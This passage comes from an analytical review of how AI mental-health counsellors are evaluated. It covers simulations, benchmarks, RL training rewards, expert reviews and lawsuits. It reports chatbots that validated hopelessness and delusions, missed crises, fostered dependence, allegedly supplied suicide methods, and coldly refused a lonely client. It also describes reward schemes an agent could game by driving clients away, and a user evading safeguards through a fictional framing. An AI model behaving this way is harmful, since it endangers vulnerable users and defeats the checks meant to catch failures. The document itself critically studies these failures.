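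The agents rank differently again on crisis handling. Both MI agents assessed danger significantly more often than Character.AI, and ChatGPT MI did so more often than ChatGPT Basic. These differences probably have little to do with motivational interviewing, because only the MI agents had instructions to look for crises and respond to them. Once a crisis was apparent, the two ChatGPT versions and Gemini MI attempted de-escalation about equally often.

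Counts of crises and crisis steps are also hard to interpret without knowing how often clients were in danger. Harmful AI had far fewer crises involving suicidal intent than the other agents, probably because its clients left before disclosing any. A high count can mean that an agent makes clients suicidal, or that clients trust it enough to disclose suicidal intent. The share of crises in which the counsellor took each step is the useful figure for judging crisis handling.

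### Did the MI prompt cause more harm?

ChatGPT MI and ChatGPT Basic are the same model with different prompts, and ChatGPT MI had 67% more adverse events. Steenstra and colleagues treat this as evidence that a specialised prompt can make a model less safe. They suggest that playing a therapist may override some of the caution the model learned in general safety training. Since the MI prompt also covered crises, the comparison could not isolate the effect of MI. A more basic problem is that clients of the two versions did not have equal time in which to suffer adverse events.

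Each session leads to one simulated week, and adverse events happen in those weeks. A client who leaves after the first session has one week in the data, while a client who stays to the end has four. Steenstra and colleagues added up each client's events over all sessions and compared the totals with a Poisson model, a standard method for counts. The usual way to allow for unequal time is to include the number of sessions:

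log(expected events) = log(number of sessions) + effect of the agent

Their description of the analysis mentions no such adjustment. They also do not report how many sessions each agent held, so an exact rate for each agent cannot be calculated. The four agents and the booklet together had 1,598 events in 339 sessions, or 4.7 per session.

The first-session results allow a rough estimate of the number of events in each condition, because every client had had exactly one session by then. ChatGPT Basic's clients had 0.73 times as many events as Harmful AI's (p = 0.004). In a Poisson model, the standard error of the log ratio of two counts, a and b, is √(1/a + 1/b), so this ratio and p-value imply about 195 events for Harmful AI. Comparisons with other agents give similar figures. The published results also include the number of clients who dropped out.

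| Condition | Dropouts after first session (of 30) | Events per client in first week (estimate) | Total events, all sessions | Sessions needed to reach that total at the first-week rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2 | 4.4 | 489 | 111 |
| ChatGPT MI | 8 | 5.3 | 362 | 68 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 4.8 | 268 | 56 |
| Gemini MI | 12 | 4.8 | 262 | 54 |
| ChatGPT Basic | 17 | 4.7 | 217 | 46 |

The last column adds up to 335 sessions, close to the actual 339, so events seem to have continued at about the same rate from week to week, and how long clients stayed can explain most of the difference between the totals. The booklet had the fewest events in the first week but the most overall because almost nobody stopped reading it after one instalment. ChatGPT Basic looked safest partly because more than half of its clients left after the first session.

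Some difference between the two ChatGPT versions may remain. In the first week, the MI version's clients had about 13% more events. Excluding dropout, which is one of the ten kinds of event, the gap would be about 20%. Either gap could easily be due to chance. The estimate also assumes that each agent's rate stayed constant, but one agent's could have risen while another's fell. Still, the evidence that MI prompting raised harm is much weaker than the totals suggest.

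Judged by total events, Harmful AI would also be the safest of the six conditions. Its 30 clients had about 195 events, fewer than ChatGPT Basic's 217, because they all left at once. Steenstra and colleagues excluded Harmful AI from this comparison, so that absurd ranking does not appear in their results. In the first week, clients had about 6.5 events each with Harmful AI, which insulted them, and 4.4 with a booklet. If the model invents four or five misfortunes a week for almost everyone, the count is weak evidence about the counsellor.

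Adjusting for time does not remove every difference between agents. Gemini MI had 2 decompensation crises and Character.AI had 13, though they probably held about the same number of sessions. ChatGPT Basic had 3 suicides in the fewest sessions of any agent, so its result looks worse after adjustment, but 3 is still a very small number.

The problem also affects what people conclude from the data. Steenstra and colleagues showed a dashboard of the results to nine clinicians, developers, testers and policy experts. Clinicians noticed that Character.AI had high client ratings and many adverse events, and one recalled early clients who liked them but did badly. Though therapists may well recognise this pattern, the simulation provides little evidence of it, because Character.AI's estimated first-week adverse-event rate was almost the same as those of Gemini MI and ChatGPT Basic.

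A better simulation would follow all 30 clients for four weeks whether or not they kept attending, as good clinical trials try to do. Driving clients away would then not improve an agent's results. Researchers could also stop treating every departure as harm. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that people with milder alcohol problems commonly leave after one or two MI sessions, even when their care is good.

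### When agreement makes things worse

The transcripts show more clearly than the totals how a conversation can go wrong. Steenstra and colleagues read the transcripts that contained decompensation crises and found that the main cause was co-rumination, going over a problem repeatedly without moving towards a solution.

In the published examples from Character.AI, a simulated client describes despair through a metaphor. The agent accepts the metaphor and discusses its details, and the client answers each suggestion with something bleaker. Later the agent agrees with a premise of the metaphor, and the client draws a hopeless conclusion from it. In the last example, the agent repeats a parent's contempt for the client and endorses much of it. This simulated client died by suicide after the session.

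Many such replies would score well on fidelity, since they pick up what the client means and develop it. In the first session, Character.AI's share of complex reflections was 87 percentage points above Harmful AI's, so it must have been at least 87%, compared with a threshold of 50% for "good". The client may also feel understood. According to its recorded thoughts in one session, a simulated client found the exchange validating but also took it as confirmation that things were hopeless.

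The simulation may exaggerate this problem. One reviewer thought the two AIs had become stuck in a loop with each other, and real clients might drop a metaphor sooner. Steenstra and colleagues answer that an agent that goes along with a simulated delusion could do the same with a person, regardless of how realistic the simulated client is. That is a good reason to reject or fix such an agent, but it does not show how often the problem would occur in real use.

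*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) searches for harmful conversations. Its simulated client has changing levels of distress, trust and willingness to disclose, and at each turn can choose among six tactics, such as asking for validation, showing resistance or revealing a crisis. A search program tries many branching conversations and concentrates on the branches that have led to failures. Another language model checks the conversations for six kinds of failure.

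The team tested three open mental health chatbots. When a user mentioned suicide directly in a single message, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. But in longer conversations, the search found 67 distinct routes to failure, and all three chatbots missed suicidal intent when the client hinted at it over several turns.

| Kind of failure | Distinct routes found |
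|---|---|
| Repeated validation that reinforces hopelessness | 19 |
| Missing a growing crisis | 15 |
| Empathy that becomes mechanical | 12 |
| Encouraging excessive intimacy or dependence | 9 |
| Harmful advice | 6 |
| Damage to the client's trust | 6 |

The most common failure usually began with the chatbot acknowledging a client's painful feeling, as therapists teach. The client felt heard and disclosed more, but the chatbot kept acknowledging feelings without offering another perspective or a way of coping. By about the twelfth to fifteenth turn, the client was more hopeless than at the start. Each reply looked acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who sampled single replies would probably have passed them.

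Chandra and colleagues did not use the WAI or the MITI, so their results cannot show whether alliance or fidelity scores rose as these conversations got worse. But only 6 of the 67 failures damaged trust, and those are the ones an alliance score should pick up most easily. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and, for 10 of them, agreed on whether there was a problem. All three found the validation examples concerning.

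These numbers come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't estimate how often clients would come to harm. In a test against human labels, the software that detected failures found 74% of missed crises, and 18% of the segments it flagged as missed crises were false alarms. The software also belonged to the same model family as one of the chatbots, so it may have overlooked some of the same problems as that chatbot.

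### Training for skill, with and without a penalty for danger

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether training an agent to be skilful also makes it safe, though it used CBT instead of MI. It measured fidelity with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to score 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the client and assigning homework, from 0 to 6. An LLM judge applied the scale to short conversations with simulated clients and checked for four kinds of safety failure: giving medical or medication advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious difficulty in daily functioning.

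The team used these scores to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. The reward for each conversation was the sum of nine skill scores, each divided by 6, minus 0.1 for each kind of safety failure. They left out two skills on which human raters agreed poorly.

Two CBT practitioners, who did not know which version they were reading, then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it.

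| Practitioners' ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill (0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Failed to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failed to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Failed to address poor functioning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of all four safety failures | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Skill and safety both improved in this version, which was trained with a safety penalty. The LLM judge found an average failure rate of 0.13, compared with 0.38 for the untrained model. The team also trained a version without the penalty, and the same judge found a failure rate of 0.43, so rewarding skill alone did not improve safety. This is among the most direct evidence that developers have to train for safety separately, although it comes from one small model and short conversations of five turns per speaker.

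Before training, the model scored highest with the practitioners on warmth (0.38) and understanding (0.26), the skills closest to the alliance. It scored 0.17 or less on everything else. At that stage, it failed to address crises at a rate of 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at how the model related to clients would have seen only its highest scores.

The penalty for ignoring a crisis is 0.1, while one extra point on any skill adds 1/6, or about 0.17, to the reward. A model could therefore ignore a crisis and more than make up for it by setting a slightly better agenda. A human supervisor would stop a therapist who ignored suicidal intent, however good their other skills were. In practice, the penalty was still large enough to reduce failures.

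The LLM judge's skill ratings agreed fairly well with the practitioners' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.56, close to the agreement usually found between human raters on this scale. Neither adding CBT jargon to the counsellor's replies nor making them longer raised its scores. An outside clinician also rated the trained model far above the untrained one. The judge was less precise about safety. It caught about 90% of the failures that practitioners had marked, but its other results imply that many of its alarms were false, probably more than half.

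Huang and colleagues also applied the judge to 133 human counselling sessions from AnnoMI, the public collection of good and bad MI demonstrations. The good sessions averaged 0.41 for skill and the bad ones 0.13. Medical advice appeared in 7% of the good sessions and 48% of the bad ones. The more skilled sessions were also safer, but someone demonstrating bad counselling is likely to do several things badly at once, whereas a language model can respond skilfully and still miss a crisis.

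### A strong correlation with the emergencies removed

Alliance and safety seem to agree much better in *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the health company Sword Health. *MindEval* had 12 language models, which newer ones have since overtaken, counsel 50 simulated clients with depression or anxiety for 20 turns each. An LLM judge scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. One was the therapeutic relationship and alliance, and another was ethical and professional conduct, which covers boundaries and respect.

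Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.03 for alliance and 4.58 for ethics, and a very small Qwen model came last with 2.28 and 2.31. Across all 12 models, average alliance and ethics scores correlate at 0.90, though some models in the middle of the table are exceptions. The smallest Gemma model and a much larger Qwen model both scored 2.96 for alliance, but 3.96 and 3.13 respectively for ethics.

The correlation of 0.90 provides little evidence about clinical safety, however, because Pombal and colleagues left out imminent self-harm, threats to others and other high-risk situations. They had originally included a criterion for safety and crisis management, but dropped it because the models either responded safely every time or refused to continue, so the scores hardly varied. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, found that chatbots missed many crises when clients expressed danger indirectly. The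 results may differ because *TherapyProbe* tested smaller, older chatbots, or because of how hard the simulated clients tried to expose failures.

The range of models also inflates the correlation, because a weak model that loses track of the conversation will do badly on everything. A buyer usually wants to know which of several competent agents is safer. Among the four models with the highest overall scores, alliance ranged from 3.62 to 4.03 and ethics only from 4.35 to 4.58. GPT-5 had the lowest alliance score of the four but almost the same ethics score as the leaders.

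The same judge also gave both scores after reading the same conversation. A judge that likes a counsellor's manner may rate its ethics generously, as people often do. The psychologists who helped build the benchmark noticed problems that a pleased client might miss. One thought that most of the conversations fostered dependence, because the AI supplied every solution without first asking clients for their own ideas. Another comment was that the AI reinforced avoidance by keeping clients in their comfort zone. Clients could still sincerely rate such an agent highly on a questionnaire.

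### Can a language model rate the alliance?

These experiments use "alliance" for scores given from different points of view. In *MindEval*, the judge scores the relationship as a clinical supervisor might, while in the study by Steenstra and colleagues, a model answers as an invented client. Neither study has a real client's answers to check these scores against, so such studies can establish at most that the scores agree with experts or that the persona is believable.

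Li and colleagues could make that check because they had real clients' ratings of human counsellors. GPT-4o predicted those ratings better than the counsellors did, but even its best predictions, for agreement on tasks, accounted for only 23% of the variance in clients' ratings. The bond was the hardest part of the alliance to predict, perhaps because much of what makes someone feel liked or respected never appears in a transcript.

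Human experts do not provide a firm standard either. When four psychologists scored the same conversations in the *MindEval* study, the rank correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. The LLM judge's correlations with the psychologists ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so it agreed with them about as weakly as they agreed with each other. These figures are for average scores over all criteria, not alliance alone.

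Simulated clients add a further source of error, because an agent's alliance score will depend partly on the sort of client it meets. The psychologists working with Pombal and colleagues found that the simulated clients shared information quickly and accepted almost every suggestion. Building an alliance with such clients is easy, so a counsellor could score well even if it could not win the trust of someone reluctant to talk about suicide. Clients in *TherapyProbe* had the opposite bias, because the program chose their words to cause failures.

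Researchers nevertheless use LLM ratings of the alliance to compare counselling systems. *MAGneT*, for example, uses LLM judges to fill in the WAI. These comparisons can be useful if readers treat the results as a model's ratings of transcripts. To test whether the ratings predict what clients feel, researchers would have to collect real clients' ratings of an AI counsellor and run the judge on the same conversations. They could include conversations in which clinicians had already found a safety failure, and check whether either the judge's or the clients' ratings were lower for those conversations.

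Training an agent on such ratings is riskier than using them for comparison, because the agent will learn whatever raises the score. *Preference Tree Optimization* describes one such training method. Its "working alliance" items mostly cover self-disclosure and expressiveness, whereas the WAI covers goals, tasks and the bond. A counsellor could score well on those items by getting clients to disclose more. In the conversations that Chandra and colleagues describe, the chatbots did this well but failed once the client had said something that called for more than sympathy.

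Steenstra and colleagues propose training on simulated outcomes instead, rewarding the agent when the client becomes less hopeless and penalising it when harm occurs. This is closer to what a developer wants, but much would depend on how harm is counted. If the penalty were the total number of adverse events, an agent could reduce it by upsetting clients so badly in the first session that they left before any more events could be recorded.

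## Case reports, expert review and incident reporting

Deaths in simulations are not real, and trials of AI counsellors have been too small to record many serious events, so evidence of serious harm in real use comes mostly from lawsuits. Expert reviews of conversations show how an agent might cause such harm. Public accounts of the lawsuits include no alliance or fidelity scores, so readers have to judge how attached a user was from quoted messages and the family's description.

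### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it in 2023, soon after he turned 14, and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to the television station KEYT, she alleged that he withdrew from his family because of his relationship with a chatbot, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Court documents say that he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before his death and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the chatbot imitated a character from *Game of Thrones* and that some of the conversations were sexual.

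In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She ruled that the app counts as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She was also "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the death. The law blogger Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

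A court will probably never decide the question of cause, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the terms are secret and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer.

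The chatbot in this case was a fictional companion, so it only marginally fits the term "AI counsellor". But the same platform hosts the "Psychologist" character that Steenstra and colleagues tested, and the case is also relevant to dependence. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had come to depend on the chatbots. An alliance questionnaire would not have identified those users, since it has no question about how someone would cope without the service.

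### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. They allege it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, and suggested that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam had chosen to show. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

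OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help many times and, in other messages, make the user less likely to accept it. An evaluator who counted referrals would rate such a chatbot highly. An alliance questionnaire might also give it a high score, because a user who believes that a chatbot understands him better than his family does has good reason to rate the bond highly. This is an inference from the wording of the questionnaire, and nobody knows how Adam Raine would have answered it.

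San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI so they could proceed together. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs by August. The competing accounts had not yet been tested at trial.

In their petition to group the cases, other plaintiffs' lawyers blame "harmful psychological dependency" on features of ChatGPT that include its memory for personal details, human-like empathy, affirmation of users' emotions, and constant availability. Researchers have linked some of these features to a stronger bond. For example, the students felt closer to an agent that remembered what they had told it. If the plaintiffs are right that these features are defects, a developer could raise its chatbot's alliance scores by adding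 some of them.

### A delusion and a helpline

Endorsing a delusion or supporting a harmful goal need not lower an alliance rating, and two other cases resemble these failures. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, and another that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". No trial has established what part the chatbot played in the killing.

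In the other case, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot days later for encouraging unhealthy eating behaviours (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*).

### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that strong attachment rules out serious harm. Sewell Setzer was deeply attached to a chatbot and still died. His case cannot show how often this happens or whether the attachment contributed.

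Attachment and harm could occur together for at least three reasons. Attachment might draw a person away from people who would have helped. Distress might come first, making someone both more attached to a chatbot and more likely to come to harm. This would fit the finding that lonely users of Clare reported especially strong bonds. Or the danger might come from particular replies, such as information about suicide methods, that would be just as harmful to a user with no attachment. Each problem would need a different remedy, and it is rarely possible to tell from one person's chat log which of them occurred.

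The number of cases does not indicate how often harm occurs either. JURIST cites OpenAI figures showing that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week. If 9 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, roughly the world average, there would be 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either effect. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide do not sue, and some bereaved families never see the conversations.

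The number of lawsuits also rises for reasons unrelated to the number of people harmed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more cases in the same week.

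Companies have the conversations needed to compare users who came to serious harm with similar users who did not. Clinicians could review these conversations for signs of attachment without knowing the outcomes. If they found more signs among the users who were harmed, even when comparing people who began equally distressed, the case that attachment contributes to harm would be much stronger.

### Ten practitioners and fifteen violations

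Expert reviewers can judge what an agent wrote without waiting for someone to be harmed. Iftikhar and colleagues, a team led from Brown University, worked with ten practitioners between May 2023 and October 2024. Seven were peer counsellors trained in CBT at an online support service. They wrote prompts to make language models deliver CBT, tested them in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves, and discussed the results in 60 group meetings. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and included versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3.

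The other three practitioners were licensed psychologists, who independently reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The team made these sessions from public transcripts of real clients talking to human peer counsellors. The model received the client's original messages and wrote its own replies, according to the companion paper *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024). As in the benchmark by Jha and colleagues, the clients' messages were therefore real but did not change in response to the model's replies.

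The researchers used the practitioners' comments to draw up a list of 15 ethical violations. The table compares these with the two borrowed measures. The second and third columns are predictions based on the wording of the WAI-SR and the MITI, since the practitioners used neither.

| Violation | Likely effect on the client's alliance rating | Likely effect on the MITI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience | Lower | Lower empathy |
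| Overlong replies | Lower if the client minds | Lower partnership, but perhaps more complex reflections |
| Imposing solutions | Lower if the client minds | More persuading, lower partnership |
| Validating harmful beliefs | None, or higher | None, or higher |
| Wrongly blaming the client for their problems | Lower, unless the client believes it | More confronting, lower empathy |
| False empathy; posing as a companion | Higher | Little |
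| Gender, cultural or religious bias | Lower if the client notices | Lower empathy in some cases |
| Errors that only well-informed users can correct | Little | Little |
| Mishandling a crisis | Lower if the reply seems cold | Depends on wording |
| Failing to recognise its limits and refer the client on | Little | Little |
| Refusing to continue with a distressed client | Lower, if the client stays to answer | Possibly too little text to score |

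Both measures should detect bad manners and poor listening reasonably well. They are worst at detecting violations that the client likes or cannot recognise. Some kinds of bias are visible only when an evaluator compares sessions. For example, one peer counsellor found that the software often flagged messages about female perpetrators but let the session continue when the perpetrator was male.

Two of the published exchanges show the difference. In one, a client says that they are a burden and that their father seems to wish they had never been born. The model replies that the client has shared a significant pain, the feeling of being "seen as a burden", and calls this a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the reply had made things worse by reinforcing the belief. A MITI coder would record it as a reflection, perhaps a complex one, and the client might well have felt understood.

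The psychologists' verdict is debatable. The reply describes the father's wish as the client's feeling without saying that it is true, and many counsellors would start that way before questioning the belief. Because the researchers generated each reply from a fixed transcript, we can't know whether the model would have questioned it later. The concern is still reasonable, since repeated validation was also the most common route to failure in the simulated conversations that Chandra and colleagues searched.

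In the other exchange, a client says they feel lonely and that it is "too depressing". The model apologises, says it cannot help, and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. One psychologist called this "absolutely unethical", because the client had been talking about rejection and the chatbot rejected them again. It should have given a crisis number and explained its limits with compassion. Here an alliance rating would probably have fallen for the right reason, if the client had stayed long enough to give one.

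Iftikhar and colleagues also describe the models' rigid use of CBT as "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility". For example, the models repeatedly classified quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. This judgement was about CBT and was not based on a MITI score, but it supports the suspicion that an agent can follow a method closely and still serve the client badly.

The review has important limits. The practitioners were looking for problems, and the researchers grouped their comments by theme without estimating how common each violation was. The list of violations covers only the models, so it does not show whether the human peer counsellors would have done better. Reviewers with a narrower task, checking the technical safeguards of the generative Woebot, reached a more favourable verdict. But several of the violations Iftikhar and colleagues list, such as false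 empathy, could occur in a conversation where every safeguard worked.

### Good first replies

What reviewers find also depends on how far into a conversation they read. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven open models on Chinese mental health scenarios, each aimed at one area of professional ethics. The researchers recorded whether a model broke the rules in its first reply and, if it didn't, whether it did so later in the conversation.

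| Area of ethics | Violation in first reply | Later violation, if the first reply was sound | Violation at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent, service arrangements and crisis management | 51% | 73% | 87% |
| Professional boundaries and multiple relationships | 23% | 46% | 59% |
| Competence, scope and referral | 15% | 55% | 62% |

A reviewer who read only first replies would have missed about three quarters of the conversations that failed on competence and referral. The top row is the most relevant to clinical safety but the hardest to interpret, because it combines crises with matters such as consent. A model could fail there by leaving out a routine explanation of the service. The scenarios also targeted likely violations, so the rates do not apply to ordinary conversations.

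### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official requirements so far concern procedures for dealing with danger. A California law signed in October 2025 requires chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the law alongside a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how chatbot makers reduce harm to children. Alliance and fidelity scores do not affect compliance with the California law, and having a protocol does not prove that it works.

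The US Food and Drug Administration convened an advisory committee in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Recommendations from such committees do not bind developers. The agency's device rules depend on a product's intended use, so they may not cover a general chatbot that people use for counselling.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Iftikhar and colleagues used to classify the violations, requires psychologists to stay within their competence, refer clients they cannot treat, and avoid harm. American training standards also require counsellors to learn how to assess and respond to suicide risk and how to identify and report abuse. A trainee with warm client relationships and perfect technique would still have to meet those requirements. Nobody enforces equivalent standards for AI counsellors, and Brown University's *New study*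 (2025) quotes the researchers' call for ethical, educational and legal standards as rigorous as those for human therapy.

The association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* also offers guidance for clinicians whose patients use chatbots. Most of the Belgian chatbot users who were in treatment had not told their therapist about their chatbot use, so therapists who ask about it could become a useful source of incident reports.

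A useful incident report would record what happened after the software detected a risk. In the Raine case, the parents complain that the flags led to no action. An investigator would need the whole conversation, the time of each flag, what the agent wrote next, whether a person intervened and how soon, and what happened to the client. The report should also include the client's last alliance rating before the incident, if there is one. Developers would also have to report how many clients disclosed a danger and came to no harm, because an incident rate can't be calculated without that number.
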